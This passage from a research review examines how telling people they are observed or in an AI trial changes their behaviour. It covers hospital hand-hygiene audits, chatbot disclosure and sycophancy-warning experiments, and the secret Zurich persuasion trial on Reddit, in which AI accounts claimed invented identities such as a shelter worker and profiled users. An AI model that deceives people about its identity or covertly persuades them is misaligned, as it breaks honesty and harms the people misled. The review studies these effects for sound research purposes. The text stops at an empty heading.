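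Two of the randomised trials in the review had very different results. In one, 149 academic peer reviewers knew they were in a study and 316 did not, and the quality of their reviews did not differ. This is close to a pure test of notice, but peer reviewers already expect an editor to judge their work, so one more reader may make little difference. In the other trial, adolescent dental patients who believed they were in the experimental arm had less plaque after three months than patients receiving usual care, with average scores of 54 and 78. That trial had only 20 patients in each group, and it combined awareness of the trial with a placebo.

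More recent reviewers have also struggled with the definition. Berkhout, Berbra and colleagues (2022) began their review, *Defining and evaluating the Hawthorne effect in primary care*, after a puzzling trial of their own, which tested whether posters and pamphlets in doctors' waiting rooms increased flu vaccination. Vaccination rose in both arms, while public health data indicated a decrease. Taking part may have made all the doctors more attentive to vaccination, which would bias the vaccination rate but not necessarily the comparison between arms.

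### Open and hidden observation

Srigley, Furness and colleagues compared how often hospital staff cleaned their hands with and without an auditor in sight (*Quantification of the Hawthorne effect in hand hygiene compliance monitoring*, 2014). A location system logged each hand cleaning on two transplant wards over eight months. In hallways where staff could see an auditor, they cleaned their hands about three times as often as when no auditor was visible. The increase came after the auditors arrived, so the auditors probably had not just chosen busy times.

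*Comparing human to electronic observers to monitor hand hygiene compliance* describes electronic counters in two rooms of an intensive care unit in São Paulo. The counters detected both hand cleaning and the occasions that called for it, which are both needed to calculate compliance. While human observers were present, the counters measured 71% compliance, fairly close to the observers' own figure of 65%. With no observer there, compliance was 40%. The 40% figure comes from an upgraded system running day and night, so the observers' absence may not explain the whole drop.

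The gap between behavior under open and hidden observation varies a good deal between hospitals and periods. *Identifying heterogeneity in the Hawthorne effect on hand hygiene observation* reports that in studies before 2009, compliance was 7 to 16 percentage points higher under open observation. In later studies, after a list of five moments for cleaning one's hands had become standard, the gap was 30 to 34 points. People may respond more to an observer when they know more precisely what to do, but this comparison rests on only a handful of studies.

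Vaisman, Bannerman and colleagues (2020), in *Out of sight, out of mind*, found that the effect was smaller in parts of the ward farther from the auditor and concluded that it lasts for only a limited time.

People may behave better in front of an auditor without causing much less harm. *Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* (Barnett, Olenski and Jena, 2017) examined deaths around inspections by the Joint Commission, which accredits hospitals. It used records of patients in Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for older people. Hospital staff do not know in advance when the inspectors will come, but they know once the visit has started. According to *Lower Mortality During TJC Surveys*, the study covered 1,984 hospitals between 2008 and 2012 and compared each inspection period with the three weeks before and after it.

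Healthcare Dive reports that 7.03% of patients admitted during inspection weeks died within 30 days, compared with 7.21% of those admitted in other weeks, a relative reduction of about 2.5%. The difference was larger in major teaching hospitals, where the rate was 5.93% in inspection weeks and 6.41% in other weeks. These changes are much smaller than a threefold increase in hand cleaning, but they are changes in actual harm rather than in reporting, since hospitals rarely overlook a death.

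It is less clear why fewer patients died. *Hospital patients less likely to die when accreditation surveys are underway* (Medical Xpress, 2017) reports no difference in preventable pressure ulcers or nonfatal cardiac arrests during inspection weeks. According to Miller's *Under Scrutiny*, the researchers' explanation is that clinicians became more vigilant in general. That is plausible, but it remains a guess without a measured change in care.

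People observed online usually cannot see the observer. Saha and colleagues (2024) studied people who had agreed to share their social media data, and *Don't Look, But I Know You Do* (2026) cites the study as evidence that people change their posting once they know researchers are observing it. *How we browse* (2021) found less evidence that people react to being observed. Its participants installed a browser extension that recorded their activity for two weeks. The amount they browsed did not differ significantly between the two weeks, and only 2 of 31 participants reported changing their behaviour.

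Two limitations weaken this second result. The researchers had no record of browsing before the extension was installed, so they could detect a reaction that faded but not one that lasted the full two weeks. They also measured how much people browsed, not what they looked at, so someone who read the news instead of visiting embarrassing websites would have appeared unchanged.

### When reactivity is large

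The table gives five results from the review by McCambridge and colleagues. The "less aware" column covers people who did not know about the study or had less contact with it.

| Behaviour | What made people aware | Less aware | More aware |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff in intensive care use hand rub when they should | Announcement of a 10-day observation study | 29% | 45% |
| Paediatricians prescribe antibiotics inappropriately for viral infections | Audio recording and questionnaires | 46% | 17% |
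| Swedish citizens vote | An interview before the election instead of after it | 93% | 95% |
| Obstetricians estimate a baby's weight to within 10% | Knowing about a study of their accuracy | 67.9% | 68.5% |
| Family doctors prescribe antibiotics for cellulitis | Reviewing cases with researchers | 42% | 42% |

Using hand rub takes seconds, and everyone on a ward knows they should. An obstetrician who tries harder to estimate a baby's weight may be no more accurate. The Swedish voters could easily have changed their behaviour, but so many already voted that turnout had little room to rise. *Updates and future directions regarding hand hygiene in the healthcare setting* lists three conditions that influence the effect of being watched in hospitals: many opportunities to observe the behaviour, low initial compliance, and ease of complying.

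The paediatricians had agreed to join a study of communication and did not know that the researchers were interested in prescribing. Their prescribing changed anyway, presumably because doctors already know that antibiotics do not cure viral infections. A developer who announces a trial but hides its hypothesis may therefore still get a large reaction if people can guess what counts as good conduct. The study had only ten paediatricians, and McCambridge and colleagues thought differences in how the researchers collected the data had probably biased the results.

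But a clear norm does not guarantee an effect. McCambridge and colleagues note that many of the positive results fit the idea that people conform to what they think others expect, but so do many of the negative ones. They also note that the three controlled studies of health professionals found no effect. Several of the large effects come from comparing watched periods with unwatched ones, and other changes between those periods can distort the results. This is a less likely explanation for the hand-hygiene recordings, because staff changed their behaviour when an auditor came into view.

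People also get used to an observer. When researchers sat in on consultations at outpatient clinics, patients reported 13% better care, but the doctors returned to their earlier standard within 10 to 15 consultations. Friedman's *How people respond to evaluation* also finds that the effect on teachers and health workers seems to wear off quickly. Only two studies in McCambridge and colleagues' review found effects beyond six months, and both involved repeated questioning. An auditor who leaves and comes back may renew the effect, so occasional inspections during a long trial could produce repeated bursts of good behaviour.

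There is much less evidence on whether awareness affects treatment and control groups differently. Friedman distinguishes the response to observation, which can occur in both groups, from a "spotlight" effect, in which people behave differently because they know they are getting the treatment. A spotlight effect would bias a comparison directly, but he knew of no study that had tried to measure it. The consent and water experiments suggest that comparisons can be distorted, and Hnilo's soil-testing experiment adds some evidence that a control group can react to how researchers assign a treatment. None of these experiments shows how often this happens.

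### What this predicts for an AI trial

Staff who operate an AI system are likely to react most to being watched, especially when an evaluator is in the room. Checking the system's output is often quick and they know they should do it, but they may often skip it under time pressure. A trial could therefore greatly overstate how often staff check, while the rate of harm changes much less. A trial the size of the Kenyan one would be far too small to detect a change of about 2.5%, like the one during hospital inspections.

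Staff may also change what they write down. In another study in McCambridge and colleagues' review, a memo announcing research on their records led paramedics, who had no observer with them, to document medications and allergies more often, but not medical histories. A similar memo could increase the number of incident reports in an AI trial.

Most chatbot users, by contrast, may see a notice once, at home, with nobody visibly watching and no agreed standard for how to use a chatbot. Such a notice probably has a small, short-lived effect on average. Repeated pop-up questions could have a larger effect because each one is a new reminder. Sensitive conversations are another exception, and a company that looked only at total use would not notice if they became rarer.

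A marking on a self-driving car probably affects bystanders' behavior more than a notice on the company's website, because they see the marking when they can react to it. Pedestrians who rarely meet such a car also have little chance to get used to the marking. But this extrapolates from studies in hospital corridors, where people know what the observer wants. We can't predict from the studies above whether pedestrians would become more careful or less.

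These studies are an even poorer guide to the behaviour of people who want to misuse a system. A nurse who changes her behaviour in front of an auditor is trying to meet a standard she accepts, but an attacker is trying to escape detection. He has a reason to hide for as long as the monitoring lasts, so there is no particular reason to expect him to get used to being watched. If he can easily wait until the trial ends or switch to another company's model, the trial may record little misuse however long it runs.

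The developer's engineers resemble hospital staff during an inspection. They know when the trial is running and have good reason to want it to go well. Their extra vigilance can prevent harm, but that protection ends once they relax.

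## Experiments that vary what people are told about an AI

In most of the hospital studies, people learned that someone was watching them. In AI experiments, researchers have more often told people something about the system itself, such as that it is an AI or that it has been instructed to change their minds. Telling people that the system is an AI usually makes little difference, but telling them what it has been instructed to do can halve its influence.

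### Labels and purposes

In July 2026, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (*Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots*, 2026) asked 1,500 adults in the UK to rate a policy from 0 to 100. Each person then exchanged two to six rounds of messages with a chatbot that argued for the policy, and rated the policy again. Everyone used the same chatbot, which was instructed to persuade people with facts and evidence and not to reveal that goal.

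The researchers randomly varied what people saw on the screen around the chat. One group saw a plain window. A second group first saw a card with the EU's label for AI-generated content and a notice that they were about to talk to an AI. A banner repeated this during the chat. Article 50 of the AI Act requires this kind of notice. The third group's card had the same label but also gave the position the chatbot would argue for and quoted its instructions, including the one to hide its goal.

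| | No label | AI label | AI label, purpose and instructions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average shift towards the policy, in points | 12.6 | 13.1 | 6.3 |
| Said afterwards that they had talked to an AI | 98% | 99% | 99% |
| Openly disagreed with the chatbot at least once | 7.1% | 7.5% | 15.5% |

A study may find no statistically significant difference only because its sample was too small to detect one. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr therefore used an equivalence test, which assumes an effect of at least a chosen size unless the data rule it out. Before collecting any data, they set that size at 3.7 points in either direction. They then tested whether the label could have raised or lowered the chatbot's influence by that much, and the data ruled out both. This amounts to checking that the 90% confidence interval lies entirely between −3.7 and 3.7.

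After adjustment for people's starting attitudes, the difference between the first two groups was 0.06 points, with an interval from −1.97 to 2.08. The label may therefore still have changed the chatbot's influence by about two points, or a sixth of the 12.6-point shift. Even a change that small could matter to a company whose system is close to a safety limit.

Of the people who saw the label, 97.8% remembered it. They probably learned nothing from it, because nearly everyone in the unlabelled group also knew that they were talking to an AI. In that group, 29.5% falsely remembered seeing a label. Fewer people already knew the chatbot's purpose. Those who were told it were more likely to look for flaws in the arguments, and they rated the conversation as more manipulative.

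The effect of disclosing a field trial depends on whether people learn something new from the disclosure that is relevant to the behaviour being measured. A notice that a new version is on trial doesn't mention persuasion, so it may not change a measure of persuasion. But if the notice says the company is testing whether its chatbot changes political opinions, the effect could be more like the one in the last column.

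That last step is an extrapolation, because Rauchfleisch and Jungherr disclosed an intention to persuade, not the existence of a trial. Everyone in their experiment had agreed to take part in a study, so it cannot show how people behave when they don't know they are in one. Most experiments of this kind have the same limit. In *Can Humans Detect AI?* (2026), some writers learned that software would check their text for signs of AI. The paper notes that it measured only what this notice added to the effect of being in a study.

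The experiment has other limits. The third group saw the purpose, the method and the instruction to hide the goal together, so the results don't show which mattered most. The researchers chose 60 policy issues on which a chatbot had already proved persuasive, and tested only one model with one persuasion strategy. The effect might also weaken as people get used to such notices.

Participants also had to complete two rounds of chat before moving on. Only 15 of the 1,025 people who reached a disclosure card quit before the chat began, but the participants were paid volunteers. Members of the public could ignore a chatbot if told it was meant to change their minds, and a trial would then lose the people who object most.

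A notice would have a smaller average effect in practice because some users would click past it. Participants had to keep the card on screen for at least ten seconds, but only 79.1% of the third group could later recall the disclosure of intent. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr estimate that the disclosure reduced the chatbot's influence by 8.6 points among people who took it in, assuming it had no effect on the others. If only one user in ten took in a similar notice, and it affected them as strongly, the chatbot's average influence would fall by less than one point.

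A notice like this could also distort a comparison between versions. Suppose a company compares the persuasive chatbot with a neutral one and tells both groups that it is studying changes of opinion. Users of the neutral chatbot have little to resist, so the notice would mostly reduce the effect of the persuasive one. The gap between the two would shrink, and separability would fail. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr did not test a neutral chatbot, so this is only a prediction.

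An AI label can still change how people behave where they do not expect an AI. In *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, people played games of trust, cooperation and bargaining. Some knew that an AI was making their partner's decisions, some knew that a human was, and some did not know which. In all five games, people who knew they were facing an AI made choices that lowered the payoffs. Petrova (2026) reports in *Knowing an AI is involved ruins human trust in social games* that those who were unsure behaved normally. A company testing an AI that answers customers' emails should therefore expect a larger reaction to a label than a company testing a chatbot that everyone recognises as one.

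### Warnings that change opinions more than choices

New and relevant information does not always change what people do. Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro (2026), in *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, invited 2,012 regular readers of e-books to choose a book to keep. The researchers had randomly designated a fifth of the catalogue as sponsored. When people used an ordinary search page that moved sponsored books up the list, 22.4% chose one. When they used a chatbot instructed to steer them towards sponsored books, 61.2% did.

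Another group used the same kind of persuasive chatbot, but the researchers warned them that it would promote some products and labeled each of these "Sponsored". In this group, 55.5% still chose a sponsored book, 5.7 percentage points lower than without the warning and labels. The drop was not statistically significant, but this is much weaker evidence of no effect than an equivalence test provides. The published standard errors imply a 95% confidence interval from a drop of about 12.5 points to a rise of about 1, so the warning and labels may have had a moderate effect that the experiment was too small to confirm.

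The warning did help people notice the steering. Salvi and colleagues asked participants which products the system had favoured and scored them on the share of their answers that were correct, giving zero to anyone who had noticed no bias. The average score was 17.9% without the warning and 35.1% with it. Most people still did poorly even with a label on every promoted book.

The warning may have changed so few choices because a sponsored book can still be a good one. After choosing, participants could swap their book for a dollar. The researchers then explained the experiment, identified the sponsored books and let participants decide again. The share who kept their book fell by about 5 percentage points. It fell just as much among people who had been warned, so some of them had either not taken in the warning or not applied it to their own choice.

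*Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (Ibrahim, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested warnings about flattery. Each of the 2,610 participants discussed a real conflict from their lives with a version of GPT-4o instructed to treat the user's actions as reasonable and justified. Above the chat, participants saw no message, a statement that the chatbot was an AI, a warning that it might agree with them even when they were wrong, or that warning plus a sentence about how this can harm relationships and well-being.

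The plain AI label again had no detectable effect. Both warnings lowered people's trust in the chatbot and their stated likelihood of using it again by 0.11 to 0.18 standard deviations. But people who saw a warning were about as convinced that they had been in the right as people who saw nothing, and no more willing to apologise or make amends. A small benefit remains possible. The simpler warning's estimated effect on people's conviction that they had been in the right was −0.08 standard deviations. The 95% confidence interval, from −0.19 to 0.03, includes a reduction of 0.15, which the researchers had set as the smallest effect worth detecting.

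Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that flattery may work by making people feel understood, a feeling that none of the warnings reduced, or that people accept a general warning but doubt that it applies to them. The chatbot in Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's experiment was easier to resist because people knew which position it would argue for and could look for flaws in its argument. A chatbot that takes the user's side gives them nothing to argue against. This explanation is only a guess, because the two experiments also differed in many other ways.

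If OpenAI had warned the users in its A/B test of GPT-4o about sycophancy, some might have rated the new version lower, and the company might have been slower to launch it. But on this evidence, the warning would have done little to protect their judgement. At least for this type of harm, disclosure is therefore more likely to distort a trial that measures trust or satisfaction than one that measures what people go on to believe or do.

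### When an AI judges people or learns from them

Some trial notices describe how people's own behaviour will be used, such as being scored by an AI. *AI assessment changes human behavior* (Goergen, de Bellis and Klesse, 2025) reports 12 studies with 13,342 participants, mostly about job and college applications. People who believed that an AI would assess them presented themselves as more analytical and less intuitive than people who expected a human assessor.

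In one of these studies, participants rated how analytically they approach tasks on a seven-point scale. The average was 5.42 among people who expected no assessment, 5.60 among those who expected a human assessor, and 5.85 among those who expected an AI. So expecting to be assessed raised the score by 0.18, and learning that the assessor was an AI raised it by another 0.25. These shifts in self-ratings are modest, but they could change who gets a job. If an employer accepted only applicants who scored above 6, 27% of participants would be accepted with an AI assessor but not with a human one.

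Knowing that the assessor was an AI mattered here because people thought they knew what an AI would reward. In a later study, participants ranked eight of their own qualities, knowing that the best performers would gain entry to a pool for paid research. Those who expected an algorithm to judge them ranked analytical qualities higher than those who expected a human. This difference disappeared when Goergen and colleagues first asked people to think of reasons why their expectations of the algorithm might be wrong. In another study, people who had to explain why an algorithm might be able to focus on emotion and intuition presented themselves as less analytical than those who expected a human.

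Telling people more about an AI can reduce reactions that come from mistaken beliefs about it. Suppose a hospital tells nurses that an AI will grade how they use a diagnostic assistant. The nurses may follow written procedures more rigidly because they assume this will earn them higher grades. An accurate description of the grading might stop that, but it could also show them what to aim for.

Goergen and colleagues surveyed 1,421 job applicants at a company that had not mentioned who would assess them. On average, the applicants suspected that an algorithm did most of the assessing, and those who suspected this more strongly reported adjusting their behaviour slightly more. This is only a weak correlation between self-reports, but it suggests that people in an undisclosed trial may still react to what they guess about it.

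People also behave differently when they believe an AI will learn from them. A well-known early case is Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft launched on Twitter in 2016 to learn from conversations. Users deliberately taught it to be offensive, and the company shut the account down within 16 hours.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested a more benign version of this with the ultimatum game. One player proposes how to split $10, and if the other rejects the offer, neither gets anything. The researchers told 110 people that their responses would train an AI they would encounter in a later session, and told 103 others nothing about training. The people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less, but both groups treated fairer offers alike. A second experiment found the same reaction among people who knew they would never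 encounter the AI.

Turning down an offer on principle cost participants little, because the researchers paid only 5% of the winnings from one randomly chosen round. Refusing a $3 offer cost at most 15 cents. In the first experiment, people in the training group also saw a picture of a webcam as a reminder, which may have made them feel watched. The experiment cannot separate the effect of that feeling from the effect of wanting to teach the AI something.

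A follow-up, *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024), reports five experiments. Each had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*, a news article from the researchers' university, WashU. When participants came back to play again, the researchers told them that their responses would no longer train an AI. People who had trained one before kept up their changed behaviour. A company that runs a trial with notice for a month and then withdraws the notice may therefore not get ordinary behaviour in the second month.

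Chatbot users who learn that their conversations will improve the model might likewise reject answers they would normally accept, or give a thumbs-down to train it not to repeat them. Complaints would then rise even if the chatbot had not changed. But the experiments used a simple bargaining game, and most participants had far less experience with AI than users have today.

### A sham AI

A trial notice also creates expectations of the system, and researchers can study those expectations in isolation by using a sham AI. In one experiment in *The Placebo Effect of Artificial Intelligence in Human-Computer Interaction* (Kosch, Welsch and colleagues, 2022), each person did 40 word-unscrambling puzzles without help and 40 with what they were told was an AI that read their stress through a webcam and adjusted the difficulty. There was no AI, and nothing adjusted the difficulty.

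The 75 people in the final analysis expected to solve about 24 of the 40 puzzles with the AI and 21 without it. Afterwards, they still thought they had done better with it, but they had solved 61.2% of the puzzles with the sham AI and 60.8% without it. An earlier experiment with separate groups also found no difference in performance, although only one of its two sham systems raised expectations significantly.

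Anyone relying on the questionnaires would have concluded that the sham AI worked. The number of puzzles solved was a more reliable measure, but it does not prove that expectations are harmless. In both experiments, people who expected more also tended to solve more, though they may simply have been better at the puzzles. Because the sham AI gave no advice, the experiments could not test whether high expectations lead people to accept an AI's mistakes.

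### Telling users that someone reads their conversations

The most direct evidence on how disclosure affects a chatbot trial would come from randomly telling some users that researchers were reading or studying their conversations, then comparing what the two groups asked, confided and withheld. Nobody appears to have published such an experiment. This gap is serious because the harms that are hardest to find may occur in conversations that people would be embarrassed for others to read.

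Researchers who study what people reveal to chatbots often avoid telling participants everything about the experiment, presumably because they expect full disclosure to spoil the results. *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information* (2025) tested chatbots designed to extract personal details and did not initially tell participants the full purpose. Participants in *Power of Words* (2025) knew that talking to the chatbots might expose private information, but not that the experiment would encourage them to reveal it. Neither design can measure how much fuller disclosure would have changed the results.

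Designers of AI tutors make a similar assumption, that students will ask less freely if instructors can read their chats. The tutoring system in *From Prototype to Classroom* (2026) hides individual chats from instructors so that students can ask things they might not raise in class. *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions* (2026) proposes showing instructors summaries by default, partly because access to the full chats could discourage students from seeking help. Its evaluation covered whether people found the summaries useful, trustworthy and acceptable for privacy. It did not test whether students ask fewer questions when a teacher can read them. The assumption is plausible, and a university could test it by randomly choosing which classes have chats that instructors can read.

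A few experiments have studied closely related questions. In *The Impact of a Chatbot's Ephemerality-Framing on Self-Disclosure Perceptions* (2025), a chatbot presented itself as either a stranger or someone familiar over two sessions. When it asked about emotions in the first session, people felt more comfortable with the stranger. When it began with factual questions, the familiar chatbot could build rapport before asking the emotional ones. The result fits the idea that people find it easier to confide in a listener they won't meet again, but it concerns how comfortable people felt, and the framing did not mention monitoring.

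*The Potential of Chatbots for Emotional Support and Promoting Mental Well-Being* summarises an older experiment by Lucas and colleagues, which found that people were more willing to share personal information with an agent operated by a machine than with one operated by a human. If people confide in chatbots partly because no human is listening, they may confide less once they learn that staff read the logs. A notice that only software will analyse the conversations should then have a smaller effect.

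People can also be wrong about who is listening. *Can Medical Chatbots Trigger Disinhibition and Encourage Health Information Disclosure?* compared a medical chatbot with human advisers. People who typed to a human through a computer agreed almost as strongly that they had been talking to a machine (5.12 on average) as people who really had been (5.92). People who met the adviser face to face averaged 3.10. A notice that mentions human reviewers may therefore be much more informative to users who have never thought about them than to users who always assumed that the company reads everything.

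Evidence from surveys and interviews is mixed on how many users would react. In *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots* (2025), 82% of respondents considered chatbot conversations sensitive, yet many users share personal details with chatbots. *Engagement-Optimized Care* (2026) found that, among people who use chatbots for emotional support, those who knew more about how companies handle their data were not reliably more worried or more careful. This suggests that a general statement in a privacy policy would have little effect.

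A more prominent reminder might have a larger effect. *Investigating In-Context Privacy Learning by Integrating User-Facing Privacy Tools into Conversational Agents* (2026) tested a privacy panel inside a chatbot, and seven participants said that the study and the panel had made them more cautious. One of them had started removing or faking private details before sending prompts. But the study had no randomized comparison group without the panel, and participants who have just spent a session on privacy may overstate how much they have changed.

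If a company announced that it was studying conversations, some users might take their most sensitive problems to a competitor and keep using the original chatbot for recipes and spreadsheets. Several of the people interviewed for *Engagement-Optimized Care* had chosen Claude over ChatGPT because of what Anthropic said about privacy at the time, and one used Claude almost exclusively for anything to do with mental health. If users like these switched, the company would record a lower rate of harmful conversations even though its chatbot was no safer.

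## AI trials run in the open and in secret

Researchers can measure how disclosure affects a trial only if they run it both with and without disclosure. The best-known secret AI trials, on Reddit and TikTok, ran only in secret, so nobody knows what their results would have been with disclosure. We can still judge whether secrecy suited the question each trial studied, and whether anyone could check the answer afterwards.

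### A secret trial on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, researchers from the University of Zurich used AI-run accounts to argue with people on r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum with almost 4 million users. People post an opinion there and invite others to challenge it. If a reply changes someone's mind, they can publicly award its writer a "delta". The researchers told neither the users nor the moderators about the trial, and the forum's rules banned AI-generated comments.

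*Can AI Change Your View?* used a real forum because, according to its abstract, many earlier experiments on AI persuasion relied on paid participants who knew they were being observed, which could bias the results. The researchers told the moderators that the study would have been unfeasible if they had disclosed that an AI wrote the comments, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*. They hid the study, which could reduce bias from observation, and also hid the AI, which they considered necessary to make the study feasible.

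They randomly assigned each post to one of three versions of the system.

| Source of the reply | What the AI had to work with | Replies that earned a delta | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generic AI | The post's title and text | 17% | 12–23% |
| Personalised AI | The post, plus the author's gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, as guessed by another model | 18% | 13–25% |
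| Community-aligned AI | The post, plus extra training on comments that had earned deltas | 9% | 5–14% |
| Human commenters | – | 3% | 2–3% |

For the personalised version, a model guessed these details from the author's last 100 posts and comments. In every version, the system drafted 16 replies and another model chose the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winning reply for harmful content.

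Random assignment makes the comparison between the three AI versions fairly trustworthy. The intervals for the generic and personalised versions overlap almost completely, so the trial gives little evidence that profiling people helped. The comparison with humans is weaker because human commenters choose which posts to answer, while the AI answered only posts that needed no knowledge of events after 2023. The low average for humans might reflect many careless comments, but the personalised version also did better than 98% of the forum's experts, who had earned at least 30 deltas.

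The AI commented on 1,061 posts, but the researchers analysed only 478, fewer than half, because they discarded posts that had since disappeared from the forum. People could delete their posts after reading the AI's reply, so the reply may have affected which posts survived. The AI would look less persuasive than it was if people deleted posts because they had changed their minds, and more persuasive if they did so because the replies annoyed them.

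If the three groups were about equal in size, the reported rates imply roughly 70 deltas. Even if the 583 missing posts had produced none, the AI's success rate over all 1,061 posts would be 6.6%, more than twice the human rate of 2.7%. This comparison is pessimistic about the AI if the human rate also leaves out deleted posts. The AI probably did outperform the average commenter, but the trial cannot establish by how much.

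### Why the Reddit trial cannot show the effect of disclosure

All three versions of the AI were secret, so comparing them can't show the effect of disclosure. Comparing the AI with the human commenters can't either, since users were unaware of the study whichever they were reading. To estimate the effect, the researchers would have needed to post the same kinds of AI comments for people who knew about the trial, or at least knew that an AI was writing.

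Experiments elsewhere are only weak evidence of what would have happened if the AI on Reddit had been labelled. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr found that labelling a chatbot as an AI barely changed how persuasive it was, but nearly everyone in their experiment already knew it was an AI, whereas Reddit users would have learned this from the label.

A small trial on YouTube suggests that labelling an account as AI can also affect whether people see its comments at all. *Truth Sleuth and Trend Bender* (2025) describes an account that introduced itself as an AI, fact-checked videos and tried to start debates. YouTube removed many of its first comments, probably because they included links or said that a bot had written them. The researchers then left out the links and posted less often, which worked better. They thought the label had put some users off, but they had no unlabelled account for comparison.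 One person replied "CHATGPT" with laughing emojis and did not engage further. The account was also not completely open about who ran it, since the "SU" in its name, SU Sleuth, secretly stood for Stanford University.

Hiding the AI made sense for the Zurich researchers' main question. They worried that malicious actors would use AI to manipulate public opinion, and the targets of such a campaign would not know they were arguing with a machine. Labeling the AI would have made the trial less like a real campaign.

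Disclosure would also have changed what the AI could plausibly say. Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, analysed 1,532 archived comments from the trial and found that the AI claimed a personal identity in 43% of them. These claims covered demographic groups, professions and experiences. One comment, quoted in 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*, came from an account that claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. An account labelled as AI could not plausibly have made that claim. The trial therefore measured how persuasive an AI is when it can lie about who it is, and an AI that has to argue openly may be much less persuasive.

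Hiding the existence of the study is harder to defend on grounds of accuracy. The moderators could have announced that researchers might post unlabelled AI comments during the following year. The notice would have made some users more suspicious, but perhaps of human and AI comments alike. If so, it would have distorted the comparison between them less than either rate on its own. The moderators might have refused, though one told Retraction Watch that the team was happy to help researchers who approached it beforehand.

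The delta was a good measure because users award deltas whether or not anyone is studying them. But it records only a public gesture at one moment. Someone may award a delta for a clever argument and still hold their original opinion a week later.

### What exposure did to the Reddit evidence

The researchers contacted the moderators on 17 March 2025, after the trial had ended, and the moderators told the forum on 26 April. Users were angry about the deception, the invented identities and the profiling. Reddit banned the accounts, and its chief legal officer called the researchers' conduct "deeply wrong on both a moral and legal level". The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but initially defended publication, arguing that the project had yielded important insights at minimal risk. Research Live's *Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study* reports that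 the researchers apologised, decided not to publish and permanently stopped using the data.

Secrecy may have made users behave more naturally, but the reaction to it left the results much harder to check. The success rates come from a short abstract, and other researchers cannot examine the deleted posts or test whether a different human baseline would change the conclusion. The archive that Jaidka and Ahmed used does not record which version of the system wrote each comment, so they could study the AI's rhetoric but not recalculate the rates in the table. They found that the AI relied more on outside sources and was more adversarial than human commenters.

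Even the size of the trial is uncertain. The abstract gives a figure of 1,061 posts, the archive contains 1,532 comments, and 404 Media reported more than 1,700. The figures may differ partly because the researchers wrote the abstract while the experiment was still running.

The exposure could also affect later research on the forum. Sara Gilbert of Cornell University asked whether people would still trust that they were not talking to bots. Secret trials depend on that trust. If people lose it, other researchers will find users there more suspicious, even in well-hidden trials.

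### Persuasion among people who had consented

Researchers have since studied AI persuasion on a larger scale with people who knew they were in a study. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments run between October 2025 and May 2026. The researchers paid 6,923 people to hold text conversations with an AI or a human persuader. In most of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, talked for a median of 14 minutes, and rated it again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic.

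All participants had given informed consent, but the researchers did not tell them whether their partner was a human or an AI. In the first experiment, randomly recruited members of the public shifted opinions by 4.7 points more than the control conversation did. Elite competitive debaters, including four world champions, shifted them by 8.3 points, and the AI shifted them by 4.6 points more than the debaters did (95% confidence interval 3.1 to 6.1).

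The AI was about 2.7 times as persuasive as ordinary people in the consented study and roughly six times as persuasive as human commenters in the secret Reddit study. This difference does not show that knowing about a study makes people resist AI, because the two ratios measure different things. The Reddit study counted deltas, which are yes-or-no awards, while the consented study measured average shifts. An average shift of 13 points could mean that everyone moved a little or that a few people moved a lot, so one measure cannot be converted into the other.

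The conversations also differed. Reddit users chose which of their own opinions to post and asked strangers to challenge them in public, where the AI's comment competed with other replies. Participants in Hackenburg and colleagues' study discussed one of ten preset policies in private. The two teams also used different AI models, and the consented study paid its human persuaders. Any of these differences could change the ratio even if awareness had no effect.

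The consented study is better evidence on whether AI can out-argue people, because it randomly assigned participants to an AI or a human. Any effect of taking part, such as eagerness to please, cancels out when the two groups are compared, as long as it is the same in both.

Separability could fail if people guessed whether their partner was the AI or a debater, which cannot have been very hard. The AI replied in under a second with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The researchers did not ask people to guess because most took part several times and the question might have influenced their later conversations.

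One of the experiments offers a partial check on whether people resisted the AI because they recognised it. When the researchers made the AI write at the speed and length of a debater, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like, but it became 4.2 points less persuasive and did no better than coached debaters. If recognition had been causing resistance, seeming more human should have made the AI more persuasive. The researchers think it became less persuasive because it made fewer factual claims, about 12 per conversation instead of 37. The effect of making fewer claims could still have hidden a small benefit from seeming human.

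Participants might also have given the answers the researchers seemed to want (a demand effect). To see whether the changes lasted, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 people again in September 2026, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 to 0.4, which was no longer distinguishable from zero. The researchers argue that politeness is unlikely to explain an effect that persists for months, which is a fair argument for the part that persisted. The rest may have been real persuasion that wore off, or partly a demand effect, and the follow-up cannot separate the two.

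A final experiment measured donations, so participants had to give up money to be polite. They could donate any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control conversation, professional fundraisers raised the average donation by 6.6 pence and the AI raised it by 21.3 pence.

Both the open study and the secret one therefore found that AI can be more persuasive than people, and the open study has a stronger design and data that others can reanalyse. Secrecy was not needed to find this out. However, a study that asks for consent cannot easily estimate how often an AI would persuade people who never agreed to the conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues acknowledge that such people may respond differently, and that it is hard to get people to argue with a chatbot for 14 minutes without paying them.

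### TikTok's missing safeguard

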